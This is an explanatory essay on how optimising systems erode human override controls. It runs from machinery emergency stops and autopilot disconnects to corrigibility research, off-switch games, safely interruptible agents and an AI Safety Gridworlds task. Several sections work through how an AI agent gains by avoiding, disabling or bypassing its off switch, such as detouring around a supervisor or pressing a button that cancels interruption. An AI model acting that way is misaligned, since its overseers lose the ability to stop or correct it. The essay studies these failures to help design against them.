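# Does optimising a system's operations erode its human override controls?

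## What is an override, and how can it be eroded?

An override is a control that lets a person stop, correct or take over from an automatic system. Examples include the red emergency-stop button on a factory machine and the switch on an airliner's control wheel that disconnects the autopilot. Although these controls go unused on most days, engineers fit them because automatic systems sometimes do the wrong thing, and a person who notices in time needs a quick way to step in.

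The people who run a factory or an airline also spend much of their time making it cheaper and faster, and they leave part of that work to software. A button that interrupts production costs money each time someone presses it, and a spare machine costs money even when idle. The worry is that people or software cutting these costs will also cut back the override controls, without anyone intending it.

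### The basic terms

A platform is a vehicle, plant, vessel or software service that people operate as one system, such as a ferry with its engines and navigation equipment, or an online payment service that runs on hundreds of computers. An optimiser is any process that changes a system to improve a measured result, such as a program that plans delivery rounds, a learning algorithm that adjusts its behaviour after each trial, or a company whose managers cut the budget every quarter. Calling something an optimiser implies nothing about its intentions. The objective is the measured quantity that the optimiser tries to raise or lower, such as litres of fuel per parcel delivered. What an objective leaves out matters a great deal, and this one leaves out whether the van's handbrake works.

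Safety standards rank this kind of override, the emergency stop, above a machine's other functions. ISO (1996), the international standards body, required the stop to take priority over all of them in every operating mode, but without impairing equipment for freeing trapped people. The later edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), keeps that priority and lets a person trigger the stop with a single action. The European Union's machinery safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also covers resets. The stop command must hold until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset may permit a restart but not cause one. Manufacturers must comply with the regulation from 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) from Pilz, a German company that sells safety equipment.

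Pilots can overrule an autopilot by switching it off or by pushing against it. The eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, the US regulation on airliner autopilots, requires a quick-disconnect control on both control wheels. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a guidance document from the US aviation regulator, uses "override" only for pushing against the autopilot, which it defines as an action by the crew to prevent, oppose or alter what the automatic system is doing without first disengaging it. A similar rule for helicopters, the eCFR's *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot. A broader definition that includes switching the autopilot off suits the question of erosion better, because a pilot who loses either method loses a way to take back control.

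A safety function is a manual or automatic function meant to prevent or limit harm. The European Union's legal definition also requires that its failure could increase risk. DGUV, the German accident insurers' organisation, cites a stricter wording from the machinery standard EN ISO 12100, under which failure can increase the risk immediately. If the emergency stop fails on a machine that is otherwise running smoothly, the risk rises immediately, but output, speed and everything else in the production report stay the same. Overrides and safety functions only partly overlap. Switching a camera to manual focus is an override with no safety purpose, while a smoke alarm is a safety function that works without anyone activating it.

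Redundancy means having spare parts, people or capacity that matter only when something else fails, such as a hospital's backup generator. The European Union requires self-propelled machines to have redundant brakes where safety calls for it, so the driver must have an emergency stopping device with a fully independent control in case the main one fails. Bypassing a safety function means disabling it while the system keeps running. For example, an office worker might prop a fire door open on a hot afternoon, which makes the building more comfortable but leaves the door unable to hold back a fire.

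### Why these controls look like waste

Suppose a packing machine has a guard that stops it whenever someone opens the cover. The machine jams twenty times a shift, and the guard adds thirty seconds to clearing each jam. That adds up to ten minutes a shift, or forty hours over a year of 240 shifts. Suppose also that without the guard there would be a 5 per cent chance of a serious injury each year. A manager who removes the guard then has a 77 per cent chance (0.95 to the fifth power) of saving 200 hours over five years with no serious injuries. The numbers are invented, but protection against rare events typically has a frequent drawback and a benefit that is seldom needed. The benefit is also harder to see in the machine's log, which records every stop but not the injuries that the guard prevented.

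One drawback of an override is that it can be triggered by accident. The FAA wants an autopilot to disengage when a pilot pushes hard on the controls, but not when a pilot gently bumps the control column while climbing into the seat. On some aircraft types, the threshold outside the approach has been a force of 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms). The FAA has accepted higher thresholds for certain approach, landing and go-around operations, to reduce what it calls nuisance disengagements. Pilots of those aircraft get fewer unwanted disconnections close to the ground, but must push harder there to disconnect the autopilot on purpose.

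Backups also need looking after. Under the same FAA guidance, where an aircraft needs an alternative way of disconnecting the autopilot, designers should consider latent failure, meaning a fault that goes unnoticed in a part nobody is using. A spare generator that nobody starts, for example, may have been broken for months. Testing it takes fuel and a technician's time, and usually finds no fault.

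Drawbacks like these give people a reason to interfere with safety devices. Pilz's *Functional safety* warns that the incentive to tamper with them will increase if designers neglect productivity. Pilz sells such devices and gives no figures, so this is at most an informed opinion. The European Union's requirements are consistent with it, though. Guards must obstruct the view of the work as little as possible and allow tool changes and maintenance, if possible without being removed.

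### Who overrides whom

People speak of "overriding" in at least three situations. A person may override a machine, as when a pilot pushes against the autopilot. A machine may override a person, as when a car with a breath-test lock will not start for a driver who has been drinking. A subtler example from aviation is automatic thrust with a "wake-up" mode, which engages by itself to protect against unsafe speeds. The FAA says this may be acceptable if the crew can clearly see that the mode has engaged and why. Finally, a person may bypass an automatic guard, for example by taping down the switch on a safety gate so that the machine runs with the gate open.

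The mechanic and the pilot are the pair most easily confused because both prevail over an automatic system, but the pilot is using a safety function and the mechanic is defeating one. A general policy of letting the human prevail would protect the pilot's action but also encourage the mechanic's.

Evidence about one situation does not automatically apply to another. If a survey found that many mechanics tape down gate switches, it would show that people in a hurry will defeat an automatic guard that slows them, but it would not by itself show that a program will avoid a human supervisor. The mechanic knows what the switch is for and can picture the injury, while the program has only an objective and a set of permitted moves. The program might avoid the control more readily than a person would, because it has no fear of injury, or it might never do so, because none of its permitted moves affects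 the control. An accident in which automation kept working against the crew can reveal a dangerous machine override without showing that cost-cutting took away the pilots' controls. These cases may share a common incentive, but showing that requires evidence from each.

### A port terminal

A container terminal might use driverless vehicles to carry containers between the quay cranes and the storage yard. A program chooses the route for each trip to maximise the number of containers moved per hour. The direct route goes over a crossing. A supervisor watches the crossing and can stop any approaching vehicle, for example if someone is on the road or a load has shifted. A second, somewhat longer route avoids the crossing, so the supervisor cannot stop vehicles that take it.

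Some of the supervisor's stops prevent an accident, and many turn out to have been unnecessary. Every stop halts the vehicle and lowers the hourly count. The program has no information about the supervisor, but its travel times include the stops, and these delays can be enough to make it select the longer route.

Maintenance crews work along both routes, and loads can shift on either. Vehicles sent away from the crossing are therefore still dangerous, but the supervisor's control no longer reaches them. If the only danger were to people walking over the crossing, sending vehicles elsewhere would make the terminal safer.

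The terminal is invented. The nearest published rules are the European Union's requirements for "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work without an operator's permanent attention. Such a machine must protect people by itself, by working inside a guarded enclosure, detecting people and obstacles, or both. The supervisor's stop is therefore a backup for when the sensors miss something, which makes it easy to regard as superfluous. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it may only let the supervisor remotely stop the machine, start it, or bring it to a safe position and state. It must also give the supervisor a complete view of the machine's movements across its whole travel and working area, and the machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive. The invented terminal doesn't meet all these requirements. A real terminal that did would leave much less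 room for a detour out of the supervisor's sight.

### Four forms of erosion

Erosion is the loss of a safety function as a by-product of pursuing another objective, without a decision that the function is no longer needed. At the terminal it could take four forms:

1. Someone removes the control. Contractors rebuild the crossing to a tighter budget, and the new version has no stop panel.
2. Someone disables or weakens it. Technicians add a delay of a few seconds before a vehicle obeys the stop command, so that brief false alarms no longer hold up traffic.
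3. The system arranges its work so that the control seldom comes into play. The program sends nearly every vehicle by the longer route.
4. The control remains, but nobody can use it in time. The supervisor now watches six crossings on one screen and sees the shifted load after the vehicle has gone by.

An inspector would notice the missing panel on the first visit and could find the delay with a stopwatch. The detour is harder to detect because the panel is in place and passes every test, and the log shows fewer stops than last year, which looks like progress. Rules about tampering may not cover it either. The European Union requires that guards not be easy to bypass. It also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates while learning. A program that picks one permitted route over another has not bypassed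 a guard and may not have changed any settings.

Pilots can face a problem similar to the overloaded supervisor's. The FAA describes cases in which an autopilot worked normally but at the limit of its authority for a long time, for example to hold the aircraft against uneven icing, while the crew did not know anything was wrong. When such an autopilot disengages, the aircraft can roll or pitch abruptly, and the surprised pilots may lose control. This can happen even when the disconnect button works. These cases provide no evidence about cost pressure, so they show how a working control can fail to help but are not examples of erosion.

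One form of erosion can also lead to another. After a year, the routing program's detours have left the supervisor with almost nothing to do, and a manager looking for savings finds a post that hardly anyone seems to need.

### Erosion and decision

An override can be missing or weak without having been eroded. The European Union does not require an emergency stop on machines where one would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. The FAA knowingly weakens a control when it accepts a higher override force for landing, and it gives a reason that concerns the flight itself. People sometimes have good grounds for removing an override entirely. These cases differ from erosion because somebody identified the safety function, asked what harm it prevents, and concluded that the platform could do without it or had something better. If that conclusion is mistaken,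 the remedy is a better review, whereas erosion happens without any review.

The same goes for temporary measures. Mechanics sometimes have to run a machine with its guard open, and the European Union allows this deliberate bypass only if other protections replace the guard. The mode selector must simultaneously shut off all other operating modes, allow dangerous movements only while the operator holds down a control, restrict those movements to conditions of reduced risk, and prevent the machine's sensors from triggering them. If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, other protective measures must make the work area safe.

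The boundary is less clear when someone approves a change without considering its effect on the override. If a committee approves the terminal's new routing plan after looking only at containers per hour, the loss of the supervisor's stop still counts as erosion, because the committee never considered whether the stop was needed. A bypass can also stay in place after the reason for it has passed. A technician might switch off a faulty sensor for an afternoon's repair, with permission and a note in the log, but if the sensor is still off a year later, nobody decided to leave it off that long.

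## Why would an optimiser work against a control it was never told to remove?

At the container terminal, the routing program can send a vehicle over the crossing (route A), where a supervisor can stop it, or along a longer route out of the supervisor's reach (route B). Suppose the supervisor stops 1 in 20 trips on route A, and each stop delays the vehicle by 10 minutes. The stops then add an average of 0.5 minutes per trip. Route B takes 0.2 minutes longer to drive but has no stops, so it is 0.3 minutes faster on average, and a program that minimises average trip time will choose it. The program would also avoid a slow gate that caused the same delays.

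### What the travel times leave out

The stops can also save time by preventing collisions. Suppose 1 stop in 1,000 prevents a collision that would waste 20,000 minutes of vehicle time (say, 100 vehicles standing idle for 200 minutes each). The hazards are the same on both routes, but the supervisor can act only on route A. The supervisor stops 1 trip in 20 there, which prevents one collision every 20,000 trips and saves an average of 1 minute a trip.

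| Average cost per trip, in minutes | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's stops | 0.5 | 0 |
| Extra driving | 0 | 0.2 |
| Collisions | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Route A is better by 0.7 minutes a trip, but a trial is unlikely to show this. In 1,000 trips on route A, the supervisor makes about 50 stops, and the chance that any of them prevents a collision is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.999^50). Even a stop that prevented one would appear in the log only as a 10-minute delay, so the evidence for route A has to come from a collision on route B. The chance of a collision in 1,000 trips on route B is also about 5 per cent. In the other 95 per cent of trials, no collision occurs and route B appears better by about 0.3 minutes a trip.

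A longer trial would help, but it would need about 60,000 trips on route B for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collision, and it would include three collisions on average. A short trial that happened to include one would make route B look worse than it is. Spread over 1,000 trips, a single collision adds 20 minutes a trip, which is 20 times the true figure.

### Three conditions

The program's detour depends on three conditions:

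1. Using the control lowers the measured result.
2. The optimiser can affect how often the control comes into play.
3. The benefit of the control is missing from the measured result, or is too rare to appear in the optimiser's data.

Removing any one of these conditions ends the detour. If a stop took 3 minutes instead of 10, the stops would add 0.15 minutes a trip, less than the extra driving on route B, and the program would stay on route A. If the program could choose only which vehicle carries which container, with the roads fixed, the stops would still lower its score but it could not avoid them. And if someone who understood the danger added the expected 1 minute a trip to the time counted for route B, the program would choose route A because its calculation would include the danger.

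A company can meet all three conditions as easily as a program can. Its managers see the cost of idle vehicles every month, they decide how many supervisors to employ, and they may go a whole career without a serious collision. We can expect less trouble where a condition is not met. For example, an autopilot's disconnect switch costs almost nothing on a flight where nobody uses it, so an airline has little to gain from removing it, although keeping pilots trained to use it does cost money.

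### Penalties and hard constraints

The terminal's owner could add a penalty to the program's score for every trip that avoids the crossing. A penalty of 0.2 minutes would worsen the score, but the program would still pick route B because its advantage is 0.3 minutes. Every trip in this example has the same figures, so not even a few vehicles would return to the crossing. The program would switch only if the penalty were above 0.3 minutes.

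A penalty that works today can also fail later, when the supervisor considers the traffic most dangerous. Suppose the owner sets the penalty at 0.5 minutes, and the supervisor then begins to stop 1 trip in 10 because the yard has become busier. The stops now add an average of 1 minute to each trip, and route B's advantage rises to 0.8 minutes. That is more than the penalty, so the program returns to the detour.

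A hard constraint is a limit that the optimiser may not cross at any gain. The owner might require that a supervisor be able to stop every vehicle throughout its trip. Route B then drops out before the program compares any times, and it would do so even if it saved half an hour. A penalty has the same effect only if it exceeds every possible gain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, take this to its limit. They argue that a machine should count evading shutdown as infinitely worse than any failure at its task, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can stop AI systems. (On a "non-Archimedean" scale, no number of small gains adds up to one large loss.)

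Hard constraints have drawbacks too. If the only danger at the terminal were to people walking over the crossing, the constraint would force vehicles onto the slower and more dangerous route. The wording also matters, because a rule that every vehicle must use the crossing would still let the program concentrate trips in the supervisor's meal breaks, when nobody is there to press the button. *The Law of Stop* adds that the surrounding infrastructure must be able to cope when the machine moves to a safe state. A vehicle could obey the constraint and still be in danger if it halted under a moving crane.

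### A machine that can foresee being switched off

The routing program has data only on travel times, but a more capable machine might recognise its own off switch and predict when someone will use it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave an early statement of the problem this raises. The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and keeps later versions of itself correctable. This is difficult to achieve because a machine achieves more of almost any goal by running than by being off. Shutdown therefore lowers the measured result, just as the supervisor's stops do.

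Soares and colleagues expected trouble only from machines with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling their shutdown code or manipulating their programmers. The milder form of the problem at the terminal requires only that the program's permitted moves include a detour.

They were also sceptical of penalties, because a capable machine that is penalised for blocking its off switch has an incentive to search for ways of staying on that the programmers' definition of blocking does not cover. They considered it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail.

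Another approach is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose normal running is worth 10 to the machine, shutting down on request is worth c, and the probability that people will press the button is 0.2. If the machine leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2c. If it can give up 1 point of normal output to prevent anyone from pressing the button, it gets 9, which is more whenever c is below 5. If c is above 10, the machine does better by getting someone to press the button. Values between 5 and 10 are safe here, but only because the machine loses reward by interfering. As that loss falls to zero, the safe range shrinks to exactly 10. The figures are invented, but they follow the model that Soares and colleagues use to prove the general result.

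Too high a reward for being switched off could be dangerous as well as wasteful, because a machine that cannot reach its own off button might do something harmful so that people press it. *The Law of Stop* reports that Vincent Conitzer has nevertheless proposed building a system whose primary goal is to be switched off.

A technique called utility indifference tries to keep the reward at the right value by recalculating it as circumstances change. When someone presses the button, the machine receives whatever it would have expected from running on, so it gains nothing by spending effort to prevent or cause the press. Soares and colleagues found two flaws in it:

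- The machine has no reason to keep its shutdown working. If it writes new software for heavy construction machinery, it will not accept even the smallest cost to make that machinery obey a stop command. Nobody has attacked the control, but it disappears from the next version because it was slightly cheaper to leave out.
- The machine can profit from bad news. Suppose a coin toss brings it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds an arm that presses its button on tails, the only case in which it keeps running is heads. Its compensation for being shut down is therefore 10, and it expects 10 either way.

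*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a broader impossibility result about the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for the shutdown problem: the machine should shut down when asked, not prevent the request, not cause it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. According to the paper, no single reward that a machine adds up over time can satisfy all five across a general class of decision problems. It proposes using separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the machine considers the reward for its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out unacceptable actions.

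### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine would keep its off switch if it were unsure what people wanted from it. It models a robot that tries to benefit a person without knowing exactly what benefits her. The robot can act at once, bypassing her control. It can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

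Suppose that, in this game, the robot's action would bring the person 10 points of benefit with probability 0.6 and 10 points of harm otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the robot waits, and the person always allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

A person who errs with probability e will sometimes veto a good action or allow a bad one. Waiting then yields 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once while e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only while e is below 0.05. In both cases the person must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted alone. The limit on e rises if a bad action does more harm. If the harm were 100 points instead of 10, a robot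 that was 95 per cent sure should still wait for a person who errs up to about a third of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Her veto is useful information because she switches the robot off only when the action would harm her, and the robot's goal is to avoid harming her.

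The robot no longer benefits from waiting for her if it treats her decisions as random. If she pressed the switch half the time regardless of what the action would do, waiting would yield 1 instead of the 2 from acting at once. Similarly, the terminal's routing program has data that record the supervisor's stops only as delays, with no link to danger, so optimisation favours avoiding them.

For a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, they derive a formula. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

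Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as it gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision if it is uncertain or if she has good judgement. It has less reason to wait if it has a strong opinion about the action and she often overrules it. The paper's example of a case where waiting would be wrong is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer her an off switch.

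*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later generalised these results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extended them to a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then it may not.

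Too much uncertainty also makes a robot less useful, because a robot that has almost no information about what people want cannot identify which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that uncertainty beyond that level reduces its usefulness more when it has more options.

Learning can also weaken the robot's incentive to keep its off switch working. As a robot learns more about its user, its confidence might rise from 60 to 95 per cent, and the error rate it should accept from her would then fall from 40 to 5 per cent. Ignoring a user who is less reliable than the robot does no harm on average if the robot's confidence is justified, but if it is misplaced, the off switch no longer protects her when the robot needs correcting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their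 game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### When the uncertainty leaves out the mistake

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values from her behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates the effect of misplaced confidence with an example. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10 per cent of cases the programmers have made a sign error, so the machine calculates +54 where the true value is −50.

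The faulty machine is uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. Her instructions can resolve its uncertainty about her preferences, but it cannot detect the sign error from them because it treats its formula as correct. The error coincides with the harmful case 5 per cent of the time, causing an average loss of 2.5 points. Since the machine can never gain more than 2, no set of instructions gives the person a positive result on average.

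Carey then adds a shutdown button, in several versions:

- If the machine decides for itself whether to obey, the button does not help, because the faulty machine still expects to do better by carrying on.
- If the programmers hard-wire the machine to obey, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A sound machine earns 1 and a faulty one is off before it does any harm, for an average of 0.9.
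- If the hard-wired machine can also take a path on which the button does not work, the faulty machine takes that path and the average loss of 2.5 returns.

The last version is close to the terminal's detour, except that this machine predicts the stop, while the routing program only records delays. Rewarding shutdown does not solve the problem either. If the reward is large, even a machine that works properly shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward just matches what the machine would have received by carrying on, small differences decide the outcome. The machine accepts shutdown if the detour would slightly lower its total reward, and avoids shutdown if the detour would slightly raise it, for example by letting the machine reuse the button's hardware.

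The 10 per cent error rate is an assumption, and a reversed sign is an unusually damaging mistake. Carey argues that other faults, such as wrong starting beliefs, would cause similar problems. But his objection doesn't depend on a particular error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem assumes that the machine reasons correctly from a correct model, but people want an off switch mainly for when something in the machine is wrong. Carey would therefore prefer a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

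### When the machine knows something the person does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops a different assumption, that the person knows everything the machine knows. In one of its examples, an assistant program is about to delete some files for a user. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

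| Result of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user can't tell from the question whether the code is legacy or modern. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code yields −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it yields +2. This policy yields 1 on average. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0, which now avoids a crash worth −5, and agrees on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average rises to 7/4. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they both want the same outcome.

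An assistant can always defer to the user without loss if she knows everything it knows. When she knows only part of it, though, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving her more information makes the best assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three system versions, the best assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. Their shared result improves from 1 to 4/3, but she has fewer chances to say no. Letting the assistant send more messages can also reduce how often it asks.

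Bypassing the user in these examples gives her a better result by the game's measure, but Garber and colleagues argue that the measure may not capture everything she cares about. If the table omits her privacy or a legal duty to keep records, the assistant could raise the score and still do something she would have refused. They do not establish how often such cases arise in real life.

They also assume that asking carries no penalty, and note that earlier work showed that the original game's main results depend on this. At the terminal, every stop takes 10 minutes. In the example with a robot that is 95 per cent sure, even a perfect judge raises the average only from 9 to 9.5, so if consulting the judge lowers the score by more than half a point, the robot does better acting alone.

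### Later replies

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty with the off-switch game, which assumes a robot that already tries to do what is best for the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a machine that reliably does so. The paper proposes a way to alter a machine's goal so that the machine accepts correction, whatever its original goal was.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether the danger is as general as theorems about shutdown suggest. Many of these theorems compare what a machine expects from running with what it expects from being off, before anyone has asked it to stop. But a request to stop, especially an urgent one, is evidence that carrying on could end badly, so a machine that would otherwise prefer to keep running may prefer to stop once asked. Concluding that it would resist even when its actions threaten a catastrophe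 requires assuming that it is badly mistaken about what people want or hardly cares about it. Thorstad thinks proponents of this conclusion have yet to defend that assumption, and he considers the existing experiments with language models too limited to establish it.

Carey's example shows that a sign error can make a machine badly mistaken, but not how common such errors are. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often real machines will have faults that make them misread a request to stop, and more theorems are unlikely to settle that.

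Thorstad also objects to the drawbacks of some remedies. One remedy is to train a machine to have no preference between a long run and a short one, so that it has no reason to prolong its operation. In a simple game where the machine collects coins, an ordinary program extends the game from two steps to five so that it can collect more. The retrained program chooses at random between stopping early and continuing, however many coins the longer game offers.

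His central reply applies only to machines that can treat a request as evidence. The terminal's routing program records only minutes, so a supervisor's stop cannot change its estimate of the danger. For a program like that, protection has to come from the objective or from limits on what the program may do. *The Law of Stop* recommends such limits for more capable systems too, through permissions that restrict a system before anyone needs to stop it and external safeguards that work without its cooperation.

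## Do optimising programs in fact remove backups and avoid being stopped?

Engineers have long used software that removes backups. Circuit-design tools and compilers (programs that translate source code into processor instructions) find and delete work that makes no difference to the result. A backup makes no difference until something fails, so these tools may delete it unless an engineer marks it to be kept.

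### Circuits and compilers

Radiation in space can flip a bit in a satellite's electronics from 0 to 1. Engineers guard against this with triple redundancy, in which three identical copies of a circuit do the same calculation and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a wrong answer. The voter is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong at once, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million.

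A design tool turns the engineer's description into logic gates and tries to use as few as possible. It can remove the protection in three steps:

1. It finds that the three copies have the same inputs and perform the same operations, so their outputs must always be equal.
2. It keeps one copy and connects that copy's output to all three inputs of the voter.
3. The voter computes (A and B) or (B and C) or (A and C). With three equal inputs this simplifies to A, so the tool deletes the voter as well.

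The new circuit is about a third of the size and gives the right output for every input, as long as no component fails. Its chance of a wrong answer is back to 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times higher than before. Ordinary tests of inputs and outputs will not reveal the change. Engineers prevent it by giving the copies an attribute, with a name such as "keep" or "don't touch", that stops the tool from merging or removing them.

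Compilers can delete safety checks in a similar way. The standard for the programming language C leaves some operations undefined, meaning that it sets no requirements for what happens if a program performs them, so a compiler may assume that they never occur. Wang and colleagues (2013) studied the checks that disappear as a result in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*. In one of their examples, from Linux, a line of code read data through a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address), and the next line checked whether the pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler could assume that the pointer was not null and delete the check as unnecessary. If the pointer was null, the program could then continue without running the programmer's error handling.

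The programmer mistakenly placed the check too late, and the compiler then removed it. Wang and colleagues built a tool to find such code, and it uncovered 160 bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. Linux developers now compile with an option that tells the compiler to keep null checks.

An optimising compiler can remove a protection from correct code. A program that has finished with a password may overwrite it with zeros so that a later fault cannot expose it. Because no later instruction reads those zeros, the compiler treats the overwrite as a "dead store", a write to memory that nothing uses, and deletes it to save time. This leaves the password in memory without changing the program's output. Programmers can prevent this by marking the memory as "volatile", which forces the compiler to carry out every write, or by calling an erasure function that compilers may not remove.

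These markers work only if people use them correctly. Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, examined eleven open-source security projects, whose developers had particular reason to know about the problem. Four projects used erasure methods that could fail, and another four had an erasure function but used it inconsistently.

### A learning program under interruption

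Unlike a compiler, which applies simplifications that its designers wrote, a reinforcement learning program works out its own behaviour by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, called the state, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many steps it estimates how much total reward each action leads to, usually counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. It increasingly picks the actions with the highest estimates. Anything that regularly changes the reward, including a person stepping in, can change what the program learns.

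*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors even though its owner considers the outdoor job more important.

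Their solution is to keep the interruption out of the task. When someone presses the button, the robot temporarily follows a fixed alternative policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. They call a learner safely interruptible if its own behaviour still approaches what would be best without any further interruptions. Such a robot doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether a learner has this property can depend on a single term in its arithmetic. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both revise their estimate for an action towards a target after each step:

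- Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest estimate for any action in the new state
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the estimate for the action that the program actually takes next

Suppose a reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed (γ, or gamma, is 0.5), as in the example that Orseau and Armstrong use for their proof. A robot can stay in a place where nobody interrupts it and earn 0.9 a step, or it can go through a place where a person may force it to take an action that earns 0. If nobody interferes, going earns 1 a step, so its total value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2, while staying is worth 1.8. If the person interrupts at least half the time, going is worth at most 1.75, which is less than staying.

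Q-learning's target uses the best available next action, whether or not the person lets the robot take it. Its estimate of the value of going stays at 2, and the robot keeps going. Sarsa's target uses the action the person forces, so its estimate falls to 1.75 or less. The robot then learns to stay where nobody can stop it, much like the vehicles that avoid the crossing at the port terminal. Orseau and Armstrong's correction, "Safe Sarsa", replaces the forced action in the target with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

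The proof for Q-learning assumes that the task has a finite number of states, that the robot can get from any state to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every state. A person who always interrupted the robot in one place would prevent it from trying other actions there. In the proof, the robot therefore ignores some stop signals while it learns, but its probability of obeying rises towards 1. One permitted schedule sets this probability at 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore a signal about 7 per cent of the time at its millionth step. Whether it obeys is decided at random, separately for each step, so it would ignore a two-step signal both times in about 0.5 per cent of cases.

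Choosing a smaller c makes the robot more obedient but slows its learning in the places where people interrupt it. ISO requires emergency stops to take priority, so a robot on a factory floor could not use a schedule like this. An engineer could train the robot in a simulator first, or stop it by cutting the power rather than through the learning algorithm.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised learner that comes to act almost optimally in every deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run it. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent machine would resist being shut down. It shows that a highly capable machine can be safely interruptible, but a machine built without this aim might not be. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle scheduled stops. A robot that is switched off every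 night at 2 am should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a safely interruptible robot acts as if the stop will never come.

### Tests in small artificial worlds

The first experiments on interruption used gridworlds, simulated boards on which a program moves one square at a time. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built one that represents a warehouse. The program must reach a goal through a narrow corridor. In half of all attempts, one square of the corridor holds the program until the attempt ends, to protect imaginary workers. A button elsewhere on the board disables this interruption, but reaching it takes a few extra steps. The program earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and each attempt lasts at most 100 steps.

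The program therefore earns much more reward on average by taking the detour to the button. If the direct route took 10 steps and the detour 14 (illustrative figures), the direct route would earn 40 when nothing interrupted the program and −100 when something did, for an average of −30. The detour would earn 36 every time. Leike and colleagues also kept a second score, hidden from the program, that ignored interrupted episodes. The direct route does better on that score because it is shorter.

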